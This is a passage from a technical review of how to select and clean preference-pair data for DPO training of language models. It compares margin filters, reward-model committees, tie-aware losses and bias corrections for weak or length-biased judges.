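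They also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policies on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, in four settings, pairing each of two starting models with each of two versions of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, policies trained on the pairs with the widest reward-model gaps beat those trained on a random 10% in every setting, by 3.5 to 9.5 points. They beat policies trained on the full dataset in two settings and lost to them in the other two. Selecting pairs by the multiplied gaps beat the random subset by 4.9 to 10.1 points. It also beat the full dataset by up to 4.1 points in three settings, but scored 0.3 points lower in the fourth. The gain from choosing wide pairs over random pairs is well supported here, while the gain over using all the data is small and less certain.

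Part of the gain over the full dataset may come from avoiding long, link-filled answers. A Mistral policy trained on all the pairs wrote answers averaging 4,189 characters, up from 1,676 before training, and filled them with hyperlinks that might not work. The policy trained on the selected pairs averaged 1,568 characters. Its win rate was 26.0%, compared with 18.0% for the policy trained on all the pairs and 19.4% for one trained on a random subset.

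Wide-margin pairs caused a different problem when Deng and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01. Some policies trained for two passes on the 6,000 widest pairs began to produce repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from about −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected answers from about −600 to −4,600. The gap between them therefore grew by about 3,000, which gives an average implicit margin of about 30 at β = 0.01. By comparison, a judge margin of 5 already corresponds to more than 99% confidence. Such runaway growth is expected in theory when the kept labels rarely conflict. A lower learning rate or a single pass over the data prevented it.

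### Removing labels that a reward model disputes

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They applied each method to four datasets, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen answers that remained, and then trained it with DPO. A separate reward model scored the final policy's answers. GPT-4o also compared 200 of them with answers from a policy trained on the uncleaned data.

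In one method, which resembles a margin filter, Yeh and Li train eight reward models on the dataset, average their signed gaps for each pair, and remove the 10, 20, 30 or 40% of pairs with the lowest averages. Another method uses a committee of six public reward models with up to 70 billion parameters, and removes a pair if more than half of them prefer the rejected answer. The table shows average rewards, which are comparable only within a column.

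| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Smallest signed gaps, removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Smallest signed gaps, labels flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, labels flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Only the 6,000 most complex prompts kept | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

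Removing the smallest signed gaps gave a small gain on three datasets and a loss on UltraFeedback. The gains are probably overstated, because Yeh and Li report the removal share that performed best. The cleaned policy had the higher reward in only 6 of the 16 combinations of dataset and share. On UltraFeedback, each increase in the share lowered the reward further, from 3.99 at 10% to 3.73 at 40%. When two other reward models graded the policies, the method beat uncleaned data only on HH-RLHF.

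Results were more favourable with GPT-4o as the judge. The policy trained on cleaned UltraFeedback won or tied 68% of its comparisons. But because this figure counts ties as successes, two equally good policies would each score above 50%. If they tied on 20% of prompts, for example, each would win or tie on 60%.

The majority vote had the highest reward on all four datasets. Yeh and Li also tested it on four other base models. Across all five models, it raised the reward in all ten cases on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The difference could come from label quality. Crowd workers labelled HH-RLHF with one verdict per pair, whereas GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback and three to five annotators rated each HelpSteer2 answer, so those two datasets may have had fewer mistakes to remove.

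This filter targets disputed labels rather than ambiguous pairs, since a committee can reject a label by a wide or narrow margin. But it also removes many ambiguous pairs. Yeh and Li found that when the committee and a single GPT-4o judge disagreed on a pair, the two answers usually had similar quality. The committee's votes tend to split on such pairs, and a split vote often goes against the label.

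Many disputed labels seem not to be simply reversed. If they were, flipping them should help about as much as removing them, but on PKU-SafeRLHF flipping cut the reward to half that from training on the uncleaned data. In a sample of 50 disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, Yeh and Li found many vague prompts, such as greetings, for which neither answer was clearly better.

The benchmark needs a random-removal control but doesn't have one. Keeping only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, less than 4% of HH-RLHF, raised the reward from 6.00 to 6.72, even though that rule doesn't use the labels or the margins. Training on less HH-RLHF data may therefore help in this set-up, and could account for some of the gain from any filter.

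### Experiments that favour close pairs

Qi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with DPO on the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit gaps. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the policy scored 2.6% before DPO.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
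| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

The smallest-gap pairs beat the random ones by about 1 point on each dataset. The sampling error of a win rate near 18% on 805 prompts is about 1.4 points, so any single lead is weak evidence, though all four favor the smallest-gap pairs. Training on almost any 10% of the data raised the policy's win rate from 2.6% to between 16 and 21%. A policy with no earlier preference training seems to learn most of what DPO can teach it here from a few thousand pairs, which leaves little for a selection rule to improve.

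Selective DPO, the baseline in the table, comes from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* by Chengqian Gao and colleagues (2025). They reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the most difficult pairs hurt DPO and that dropping them helped. They also found that larger models can make use of harder pairs, so the best cut-off depends on the policy. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, Selective DPO never beat random selection on the length-controlled win rate.

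Deng and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' results, because both used implicit gaps on UltraFeedback. When Deng and colleagues trained on the pairs with the most negative gaps, the policy won 37% of its comparisons, compared with 83% when they trained on random pairs. Qi and colleagues' rule ranks pairs from the most negative gap upwards, so it should select many similar pairs.

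The results may conflict because the selectors differ. Deng and colleagues' selector learned its preferences from a sample of the same dataset, so its most negative gaps mark pairs that contradict the rest of the data. Another group had already put Qi and colleagues' selector through several rounds of preference training. Its disagreement with a label may reflect different learned preferences, in which case the pairs with its lowest gaps would be closer to a random sample. The share of data was also different, 3% in one case and 10% in the other. Nobody has published a test that swaps the two selectors, so this explanation remains a guess.

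MixDPO, the method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, offers a way to use close pairs without relying on their labels. The paper finds that close pairs hurt when the policy trains on them with a preference loss but help when it uses them for supervised fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning only imitates the chosen answer. If two answers are almost equally good, imitating either one does no harm, whereas DPO has to make one more likely and the other less likely. Imitation could still do harm if both answers are bad, so a developer would also need a minimum quality score for the chosen answer.

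Many pipelines fine-tune on the chosen answers before DPO, and Yeh and Li cleaned the data for both stages. A filter that helps DPO by removing close pairs may also hurt fine-tuning by removing good answers. An experiment that filters the data for both stages measures only the net effect.

### Which margin, and whose

Most of the disagreement concerns which margin is small, the judge's or the policy's implicit margin. A small judge margin is a reason to doubt the label, while a small implicit margin means only that the policy has not learned the label yet, so filtering rules based on different margins can rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

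*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* (Huang et al., 2025) combines the two. Its alignment potential measures how far the policy's current implicit margin falls short of the target margin set by a reward model. Huang et al. report that pairs with high potential gave better policies than pairs chosen by existing measures, as the theory would suggest.

Deng and colleagues also combine an external and an implicit margin, but they favor pairs where both are wide. The table applies both ideas to four invented pairs. "Sum" is the simpler of Deng and colleagues' two combinations, and "shortfall" is the judge margin minus the implicit margin.

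| Pair | Judge margin | Implicit margin | Sum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | −2.3 |

If a developer keeps two pairs, a judge-margin filter keeps A and B, Qi and colleagues' rule and the shortfall both keep B and C, and the sum keeps A and D. The sum and the shortfall use the same two numbers but keep entirely different pairs.

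The two methods compute the implicit margin from different models. Deng and colleagues use a separate model trained on a small sample, which serves as a second judge. A high margin then means that the two judges agree, which is evidence that the label is right. Huang and colleagues use the policy in its current state, so a high margin suggests that the policy has already learned the preference and that more training on that pair would be wasted.

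The shortfall selects C ahead of A, even though a calibrated judge would mislabel 45% of pairs like C, so it probably needs a minimum judge margin as well. It also subtracts one margin from another on a different scale. Doubling β doubles every implicit margin computed from the same two models, and reward models differ in the size of their scores, so a developer has to rescale one of the margins before subtracting.

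Other differences between the experiments add to the conflict:

- **Amount of data.** In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a random 10% of the data did about as well as all of it. In Deng and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, it did 5 to 6 points worse. Selection has more to offer when losing data hurts.
- **Training loss.** Deng and colleagues' selected pairs also beat the full data with three other preference losses, by more than 12 points with one of them. But Yeh and Li found that majority voting, which helped on HelpSteer2 with DPO, cut the average reward there from 6.92 to 4.31 with a loss called CPO.
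- **Starting policy and size.** A policy fresh from supervised fine-tuning gains from almost any pairs, while an instruct model has already learned the easy distinctions. If larger models can learn from harder pairs, a threshold chosen for a small policy will be too strict for a large one.

Some methods don't require choosing a threshold. γ-PO, from *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, sets a target margin for each pair so that confident pairs have more influence and ambiguous ones less.

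### Using these results with a weak judge

Choosing the best and worst of several answers should also work well with a weak judge. For a rough estimate, suppose a judge's scores and the true quality of answers to the same prompt follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and the judge's errors on different answers are independent. The judge then ranks two random answers correctly 67% of the time. If it picks the best and worst of five answers, the one it picks as best is truly better than the other about 81% of the time.

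Keeping the 40% of random pairs with the widest margins would make the labels right about 78% of the time. Both this filter and best-and-worst selection need five generated answers for each pair they keep. Best-and-worst selection gives slightly cleaner labels and keeps every prompt, while the filter discards 60% of prompts. The advantage disappears if the judge has a shared bias. For example, a judge that overrates long answers will tend to pick the longest of five as the best, and the bias grows with the number of answers.

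Removing disputed labels does not transfer directly to a judge that filters its own labels, because its preferences always match them. The rule becomes an ordinary margin filter, which cannot catch confident mistakes, and catching those may be what made the majority vote effective. A developer could check the labels with a committee of larger reward models, but a committee good enough to do that could label the data itself.

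Deng and colleagues' experiments come closer to the weak-judge case in two ways. Their selector had 3 billion parameters, less than half the size of the Llama 3 policies that trained on its choices, and it was trained on only 2,000 preference pairs. Policies trained on the pairs with its widest gaps still beat policies trained on random pairs in all four settings, by 2 to 7 points.

The other part is that PairRM, a ranking model with only about 0.4 billion parameters, labelled one of their two datasets. It picked the best and worst of five answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training Llama on all of these pairs raised its win rate from 22.9% to 32.3%, and training it on the 10% of pairs with the highest multiplied gaps raised it to 36.4%.

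In both cases, however, the selector and the labeller were different models. The small selector chose pairs on which it agreed with labels from elsewhere, and the filter on PairRM's labels used an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A weak annotator that filters its own labels has no other model to check them against. An inexpensive substitute would be to train a second small model on different human labels, so that it makes somewhat different mistakes, and keep the pairs on which both models prefer the same response by a wide margin.

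## Whether removing ambiguous pairs biases the stronger model

A win rate is an average over many prompts, so a filter can raise it and still change how the policy handles close questions, topics with few examples, or questions that divide people. Filtering can also teach the policy to match the judge's own preferences, which would raise its win rate when a similar judge does the evaluation. The table lists these four possible distortions and remedies that developers could try.

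| Possible distortion | What researchers have measured | What is only inferred | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on close calls | Hard labels can push implicit margins far past the judge's | Filtering makes this worse on the kind of pair it removes | Soft labels, or ties kept as ties |
| Missing topics | A filter by judge agreement thinned some kinds of pair much more than others | The policy gets worse on the thinned topics | Quotas by topic |
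| Lost disagreement | Reward models give wide margins to many pairs that divide people | The policy becomes more one-sided | Several human votes per pair |
| Stronger tastes | Order-consistent verdicts show a stronger preference for the judge's own model family | The policy inherits the taste | Several judges, or human labels on some pairs |

### Close calls

Kim and colleagues found that a DPO policy trained on hard labels was poorly calibrated, and Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins grew uncontrollably on the pairs with the widest margins. Neither result shows that a filtered policy is overconfident on new close pairs, which is an inference that win rates cannot test.

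The clearest argument for keeping close pairs concerns the size of the differences that a model learns. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. If the first answer is better by d, then

P(first wins) = σ(d − log θ), P(second wins) = σ(−d − log θ),

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The constant θ is at least 1, and a larger θ means more ties. With θ = 1 the model is the ordinary one. With θ = 5, the value that worked best in their experiments, two equally good answers tie two-thirds of the time.

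Most datasets force labellers to choose between two answers. Liu and colleagues assume that labellers pick at random when the answers tie, which gives each answer half of the tie's probability. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to such labels underestimates the difference between the answers. Liu and colleagues do not test what happens when the developer drops the ties, as a margin filter roughly does, but their formulas imply that the learned difference would then be the log of the ratio between the two winning probabilities, which is too large.

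| True difference | Chance of a tie | Learned if labellers must choose | Learned if ties are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 38% | 1.30 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 19% | 2.15 | 4.40 |

These errors resemble the shrinkage and inflation that Deng and colleagues derive from noisy margins. The table assumes that verdicts vary between labellers. If a judge always names the same winner, the learned difference has no upper limit once the ties are removed.

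Keeping ties as ties avoids both errors. For a declared tie, the loss is, up to a constant,

−log σ(u − log θ) − log σ(−u − log θ),

which is lowest when the implicit margin u is zero. With θ = 1 it would be the 50/50 part of the soft-label loss, the part that confidence weighting throws away. Keeping ties therefore does much the same job as a soft label near 0.5, and it carries the same risk if the judge simply can't tell the answers apart.

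Liu and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation with known rewards, where the tie-aware reward model came closer to the true differences than the ordinary one, but only by 0.02 to 0.04. They then used two open models with about 70 billion parameters to find ties in HH-RLHF. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 marked 847 as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553. Because ties were rare, the researchers mixed them with random untied pairs in varying proportions, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with ordinary DPO and with a tie-aware version.

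The tie-aware policy won more often against the ordinary policy as the share of ties rose, and it won clearly more than half of the comparisons when every pair was a tie. With Llama's labels, it won more than half whenever ties made up more than 20% of the data. It did slightly worse with Qwen's labels, perhaps because Qwen called too many pairs ties. So it is better to treat a tie as a tie than as a full-strength win. The experiment doesn't show whether keeping ties is better than dropping them, because no policy was trained on the untied pairs alone.

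*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) has some evidence that filtering doesn't leave only trivially easy pairs. Chang, Mao and Qi built pairs of customer-service conversations by instructing an agent to do better or worse on one criterion: friendliness, clarity of communication, or resolving the customer's problem. They kept a pair only if two small judges both preferred the conversation that was meant to be better. On 150 pairs that people also judged, filtering raised the agreement between the built-in label and the human majority from 73% to 85%. The annotators' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose only from 1.49 to 1.51.

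This evidence is reassuring but weak. The sample was large enough to detect only differences in confidence of about 0.20 or more. The filter also checks agreement with a known label and ignores the size of the margin, and Chang and colleagues trained no policy on the result. Other figures from the same sample point the other way, with 78% of pairs contrasting bad behaviour with good surviving the filter, compared with 59% of those contrasting acceptable behaviour with good. A margin filter would probably favour wide contrasts more strongly, since it selects on the size of the gap.

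### Topics that thin out

A single threshold removes a larger share of pairs from topics where the judge's margins tend to be smaller. Suppose two topics have the same number of pairs, and the judge's score differences are normally distributed around zero, with twice the spread on one topic. Keeping the 30% of pairs with the largest margins retains 46% of the topic with the wider spread and 14% of the other, whose share of the data falls from 50% to 23%. The order rule can also remove pairs unevenly, because Mikhailov and colleagues found that position bias varies with the language and the quality being judged.

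Chang and colleagues' filter changed the mix of pairs in this way. In the human-checked sample, it kept 84% of the friendliness pairs, 72% of the task-resolution pairs and 52% of the clarity pairs, so clarity fell from a third of the sample to a quarter. The filter also improved the clarity labels most, raising their agreement with people from 62% to 81%, compared with a rise from 90% to 93% for friendliness. It removed many clarity pairs because many of their labels were wrong, so keeping them all would have preserved the mix but left more noise in the labels.

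A quota keeps the top 30% within each topic instead of the top 30% overall. In the two-topic example, this lowers the cut-off for the narrow topic from a margin of 1.48 to 1.04. If the judge is calibrated, the chance of a wrong label at the cut-off rises from 19% to 26%. If the judge is less certain about that topic, the quota does add label noise. If the judge only uses a narrower range of scores there, the quota corrects a difference of scale without adding noise. A few hundred human labels per topic would distinguish the two cases.

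Replacing each rejected pair with a new one for the same task is another way to keep the mix steady. Chang and colleagues allowed two more attempts whenever the judges rejected a pair. Starting from 375 tasks for each criterion, they ended with 355 pairs for friendliness, 329 for task resolution and 316 for clarity, much closer to the intended balance. Producing these 1,000 pairs took 1,673 attempts and cost 2.4 cents per kept pair. The success rate fell from 68% on the first attempt to 45% on the second and 36% on the third, so the missing tasks are disproportionately the hard ones. Replacement also can't restore variety within a topic, because every new pair must pass the same judges.

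None of these experiments measured whether a policy gets worse on the topics left with fewer pairs after filtering. An overall win rate could hide such a loss, so a developer would need to score each topic separately to detect it.

### Disagreement between people

Some pairs are ambiguous because people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. It counted a pair as disputed if the annotators preferred different answers and at least one felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

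The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded one or more causes for each. Disagreement over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Vague prompts that allowed two valid readings played a part in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers, which one person might notice and another miss, played a part in only 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, 20% of the disputed pairs compared two refusals worded differently. Using a single label per pair therefore wrongly treats all of this disagreement as noise around one correct answer.

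Reward models can score the two answers in a disputed pair far apart, so a margin filter may not discard it. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict HelpSteer2's average ratings, on a five-point scale, and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers. The average gap was 1.57 where people agreed on a winner, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 0.86 where most people saw a tie. It was 1.34 on pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A minimum gap of 1 would therefore drop the typical tie but keep the typical disputed pair and record it as a clear win for one answer.

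Larger reward models have the same problem. On MultiPref, a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters was 84% confident on average when people agreed and 76% confident when most people saw a tie. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would pass many of those ties.

Most of the disagreement is lost before the filter runs, when a majority vote reduces several opinions to one label. Filtering by human votes instead of a model's margin would remove the disputed pairs, as the original release of HelpSteer2 did by excluding the samples with the most disagreement. Either way, the policy's training data doesn't show that the question was disputed. Any claim that this makes the policy's answers more one-sided, or changes how often it refuses, is inferred from the labels.

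One remedy is to train on every annotator's vote, which amounts to using a soft label. When Zhang and colleagues did this with standard reward models, average confidence on MultiPref fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where people agreed and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties, but the models still did not single out the disputed pairs. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer worked better, because a wide range can signal that people would disagree about the answer. It separated disputed pairs from agreed ones with an AUROC 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

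This remedy needs several human votes on at least part of the data. Asking one AI judge the same question repeatedly can't replace them, because the variation in its verdicts reflects its own randomness. Developers would also have to evaluate the policy differently. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently name a winner on disputed pairs, and that they mark down models for asking a user to clarify a vague request or for refusing an unsafe one. A policy that handles disagreement sensibly could therefore get a lower win rate from such a judge.

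### A judge that likes long answers

A simple statistical model shows how a filter interacts with a judge's preference for longer answers. Let q be the true difference in quality between two answers and l their difference in length. Both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and they are independent, so length doesn't predict quality. The judge's score difference is q + l, which weights length and quality equally.

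At a judge margin of m, the chance that the worse answer is labeled as better is Φ(−m/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The average of this chance over the fraction k of pairs with the widest margins is exactly k/4, so 25% of labels are wrong in the full data and 7.5% are wrong in the top 30%.

| | All pairs | Top 30% by margin | Dropped 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
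| Label picks the worse answer | 25% | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| Label picks the longer answer | 75% | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| Winner's average length advantage | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Winner's average quality advantage | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| The better answer is the shorter one | 50% | 15% | 65% |

The filter removes most of the wrong labels, and it also raises the winner's average length advantage from 0.56 to 1.10 standard deviations. The winner's average quality advantage grows by the same amount. Every remaining label still follows the judge's rule, so a student that learns the rule perfectly will pick the worse answer on 25% of new pairs, however few of its training labels were wrong.

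Filtering also makes it harder to tell from the data which rule the labels follow. Always choosing the better answer would match 75% of the labels in the full data and 92.5% in the filtered data, and so would always choosing the longer answer. Only pairs where the better answer is shorter show how the judge trades quality against length, and filtering cuts them from half of the data to 15%.

In this model, filtering by margin does not increase the influence of length relative to quality, because differences in length and quality have the same bell-shaped distribution. But it can amplify a rare, strong preference. Suppose the judge is otherwise perfect, but in one pair out of 20 it adds 4 points to an answer for some irrelevant feature, such as flattery. Nearly all the affected pairs have wide margins, so keeping only the top 30% of pairs by margin raises their share from 5% to 17% and the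 share of wrong labels from 2.5% to 8.3%.

The filter's effect on the length of the policy's answers is a separate question. DPO accounts for how much longer the winner is only through the policy's own probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers teaches the policy their length directly, so a pipeline that includes it is more likely to lengthen the policy's answers. In the only policy experiment that measured length, Deng and colleagues' Mistral policy wrote far shorter answers after training on selected pairs than after training on all of them. However, they selected pairs with two models, and selecting with a single small annotator might not have had that effect.

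### Selection by consistency

The same pattern appears with real judges and a different preference. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored answers from their own model family. They scored an answer 1 if it won in both presentation orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the verdict reversed. On that scale, the preference was 0.067 over all the pairs and rose to 0.211 when they kept only the order-consistent pairs.

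Much of that rise is arithmetic, because a reversed pair gives each answer 0.5 and so adds nothing to the measured preference. Only 45% of the pairs were consistent, so removing the others would raise 0.067 to about 0.15 if all the judges were equally consistent. A real preference for better answers would grow in the same way, as quality does in the length example.

The rest of the rise must come from which judges and pairs remain. Qwen reversed its verdicts least often and Gemma most often, so if a developer pooled the consistent verdicts, Qwen's share of the labels would grow from a quarter to about a third, and Gemma's would shrink to an eighth. Qwen also contributed the most to the family preference, which fell from 0.067 to 0.037 when Awuni and colleagues left Qwen out as a judge. They treat the 0.211 as a sensitivity check, not a better estimate. They did not train a model on the verdicts,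 so the study does not show that a student would inherit the preference.

### When the student already knows better

A strong model may not learn the judge's rule exactly. If it learned the rule q + w·l, it would pick the worse answer on arctan(w)/π of new pairs, which is 25% when w = 1 (the judge's value), 15% when w = 0.5 and 6% when w = 0.2. The question is whether anything in the model's earlier training would keep w below 1.

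Pretraining may have already given the student a good sense of quality that preference training only needs to bring out. If so, filtering would help, because quality alone explains 92.5% of the kept labels, up from 75% before filtering, and few labels contradict what the student already knows. Early stopping would also help by giving the student less time to fit the labels that quality doesn't explain.

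The kind of mistake the judge makes also matters. When a small judge misreads a technical argument, the student can't easily predict the error and may treat it as noise, but a preference for longer answers is easy for any model to learn. Prior knowledge therefore probably protects a student better against a judge's errors of understanding than against its preferences. Even the protection against errors is limited, since Le and colleagues' students often did badly on new datasets where their judges did badly too. A developer can check directly for an inherited length preference by testing the trained policy on pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be better.

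### Remedies for a judge's tastes

Soft labels don't help here because their target is the judge's own margin, which includes the bonus for length. A developer who knows the judge's taste can address it more directly by matching pairs on it. In the length model, keeping only pairs whose lengths differ by less than half a standard deviation retains 38% of the data. The noise rate is 9.6%, a little worse than with the margin filter, but the winner's average length advantage falls to 0.06. The LLM-jp developers' limit on length differences works the same way.

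Averaging the scores of several judges can weaken a taste that nobody has identified, provided that the judges don't share it. Adding a second judge that weighs quality in the same way but has an unrelated taste lowers the noise rate from 25% to 20%, and a third such judge lowers it to 17%. Filtering a single judge's labels lowers the noise rate further, to 7.5%, but a student that learns that judge's rule from the filtered labels is still wrong on 25% of new pairs. A student that learns the averaged rule is wrong on 20% with two judges and 17% with three.

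The evidence for adding judges is modest. In Chang and colleagues' sample, the first judge rejected 36 pairs, and people agreed that the built-in label was wrong in 22 of them. The second judge rejected 10 more, but people thought the label was right in 8 of those. On 266 pairs where two human annotators agreed, Awuni and colleagues' four-judge panel matched 57% of the human labels, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 42%. When one judge came from the same family as one of the models being compared, 18.5% of the panel's outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. A developer who pools judges should therefore count the labels from each family both before and after filtering.

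Human labels can correct a taste that all the judges share. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. At each training step they compute three gradients: G₁ from the judge's labels on the human-labelled pairs, G₂ from the human labels on those same pairs, and G₃ from the judge's labels on all the other pairs. The update is

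(1 − a − b) · G₁ + a · G₂ + b · G₃.

With a = 1, the judge's bias cancels on average because G₁ and G₃ contain the same bias with opposite signs. But the update is noisy, since it depends heavily on a few human labels. A smaller a reduces the noise but leaves a fraction 1 − a of the bias. ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training, while PP-SSL, an earlier method, fixes a at 1.

The test used a setting close to weak annotation. The student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model with only its scoring layer trained, and the judges were smaller reward models whose mistakes clustered around length and formatting. The student received original labels for about 3,900 training pairs (5%) and judge labels for the rest. The table gives its accuracy on held-out pairs.

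| Judge | Judge's agreement with original labels | Original labels only | Both kinds pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 82% | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 74% | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Correcting the judge beat pooling the labels in every row, and when the judge was poor, pooling did worse than using no judge. ABC-Align was 3 to 7 points ahead of the next-best method, but some of its gain probably doesn't come from the judge's labels. With the untrained judge, which agrees with the original labels no more often than chance, ABC-Align still gained 5 points over the original labels alone. Extra unlabelled pairs or the training procedure may account for that gain and for part of the others.

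Frankel and colleagues also ran DPO on a 3-billion-parameter policy. They kept the original labels for 5% of the pairs and randomly flipped 10% of the other labels. The policy preferred the right answer on 72% of held-out pairs, compared with 69% with PP-SSL and 64% with the original labels alone. Random flips don't reproduce a judge's consistent preferences, so this result is weaker evidence about biased judges. The researchers also did not measure the quality of the policy's answers.

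They drew their human-labelled pairs at random, but a developer who filters might prefer to have people label the dropped pairs. In the length model, a person who always recognised the better answer would overturn the judge on 32.5% of the dropped pairs and only 7.5% of the kept ones, so each label on a dropped pair would correct more than four times as many mistakes. In two-thirds of the dropped pairs, quality and length also favour different answers, and the student needs such pairs to learn the right trade-off.

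Having people label only the dropped pairs leaves the judge's wide-margin mistakes uncorrected. It also breaks the assumption behind ABC-Align's correction that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the whole pool. A developer could instead sample from both the kept and the dropped pairs, take more from the dropped ones, and weight each human label by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection. People are also most likely to disagree on close pairs, so some of those would need several votes.
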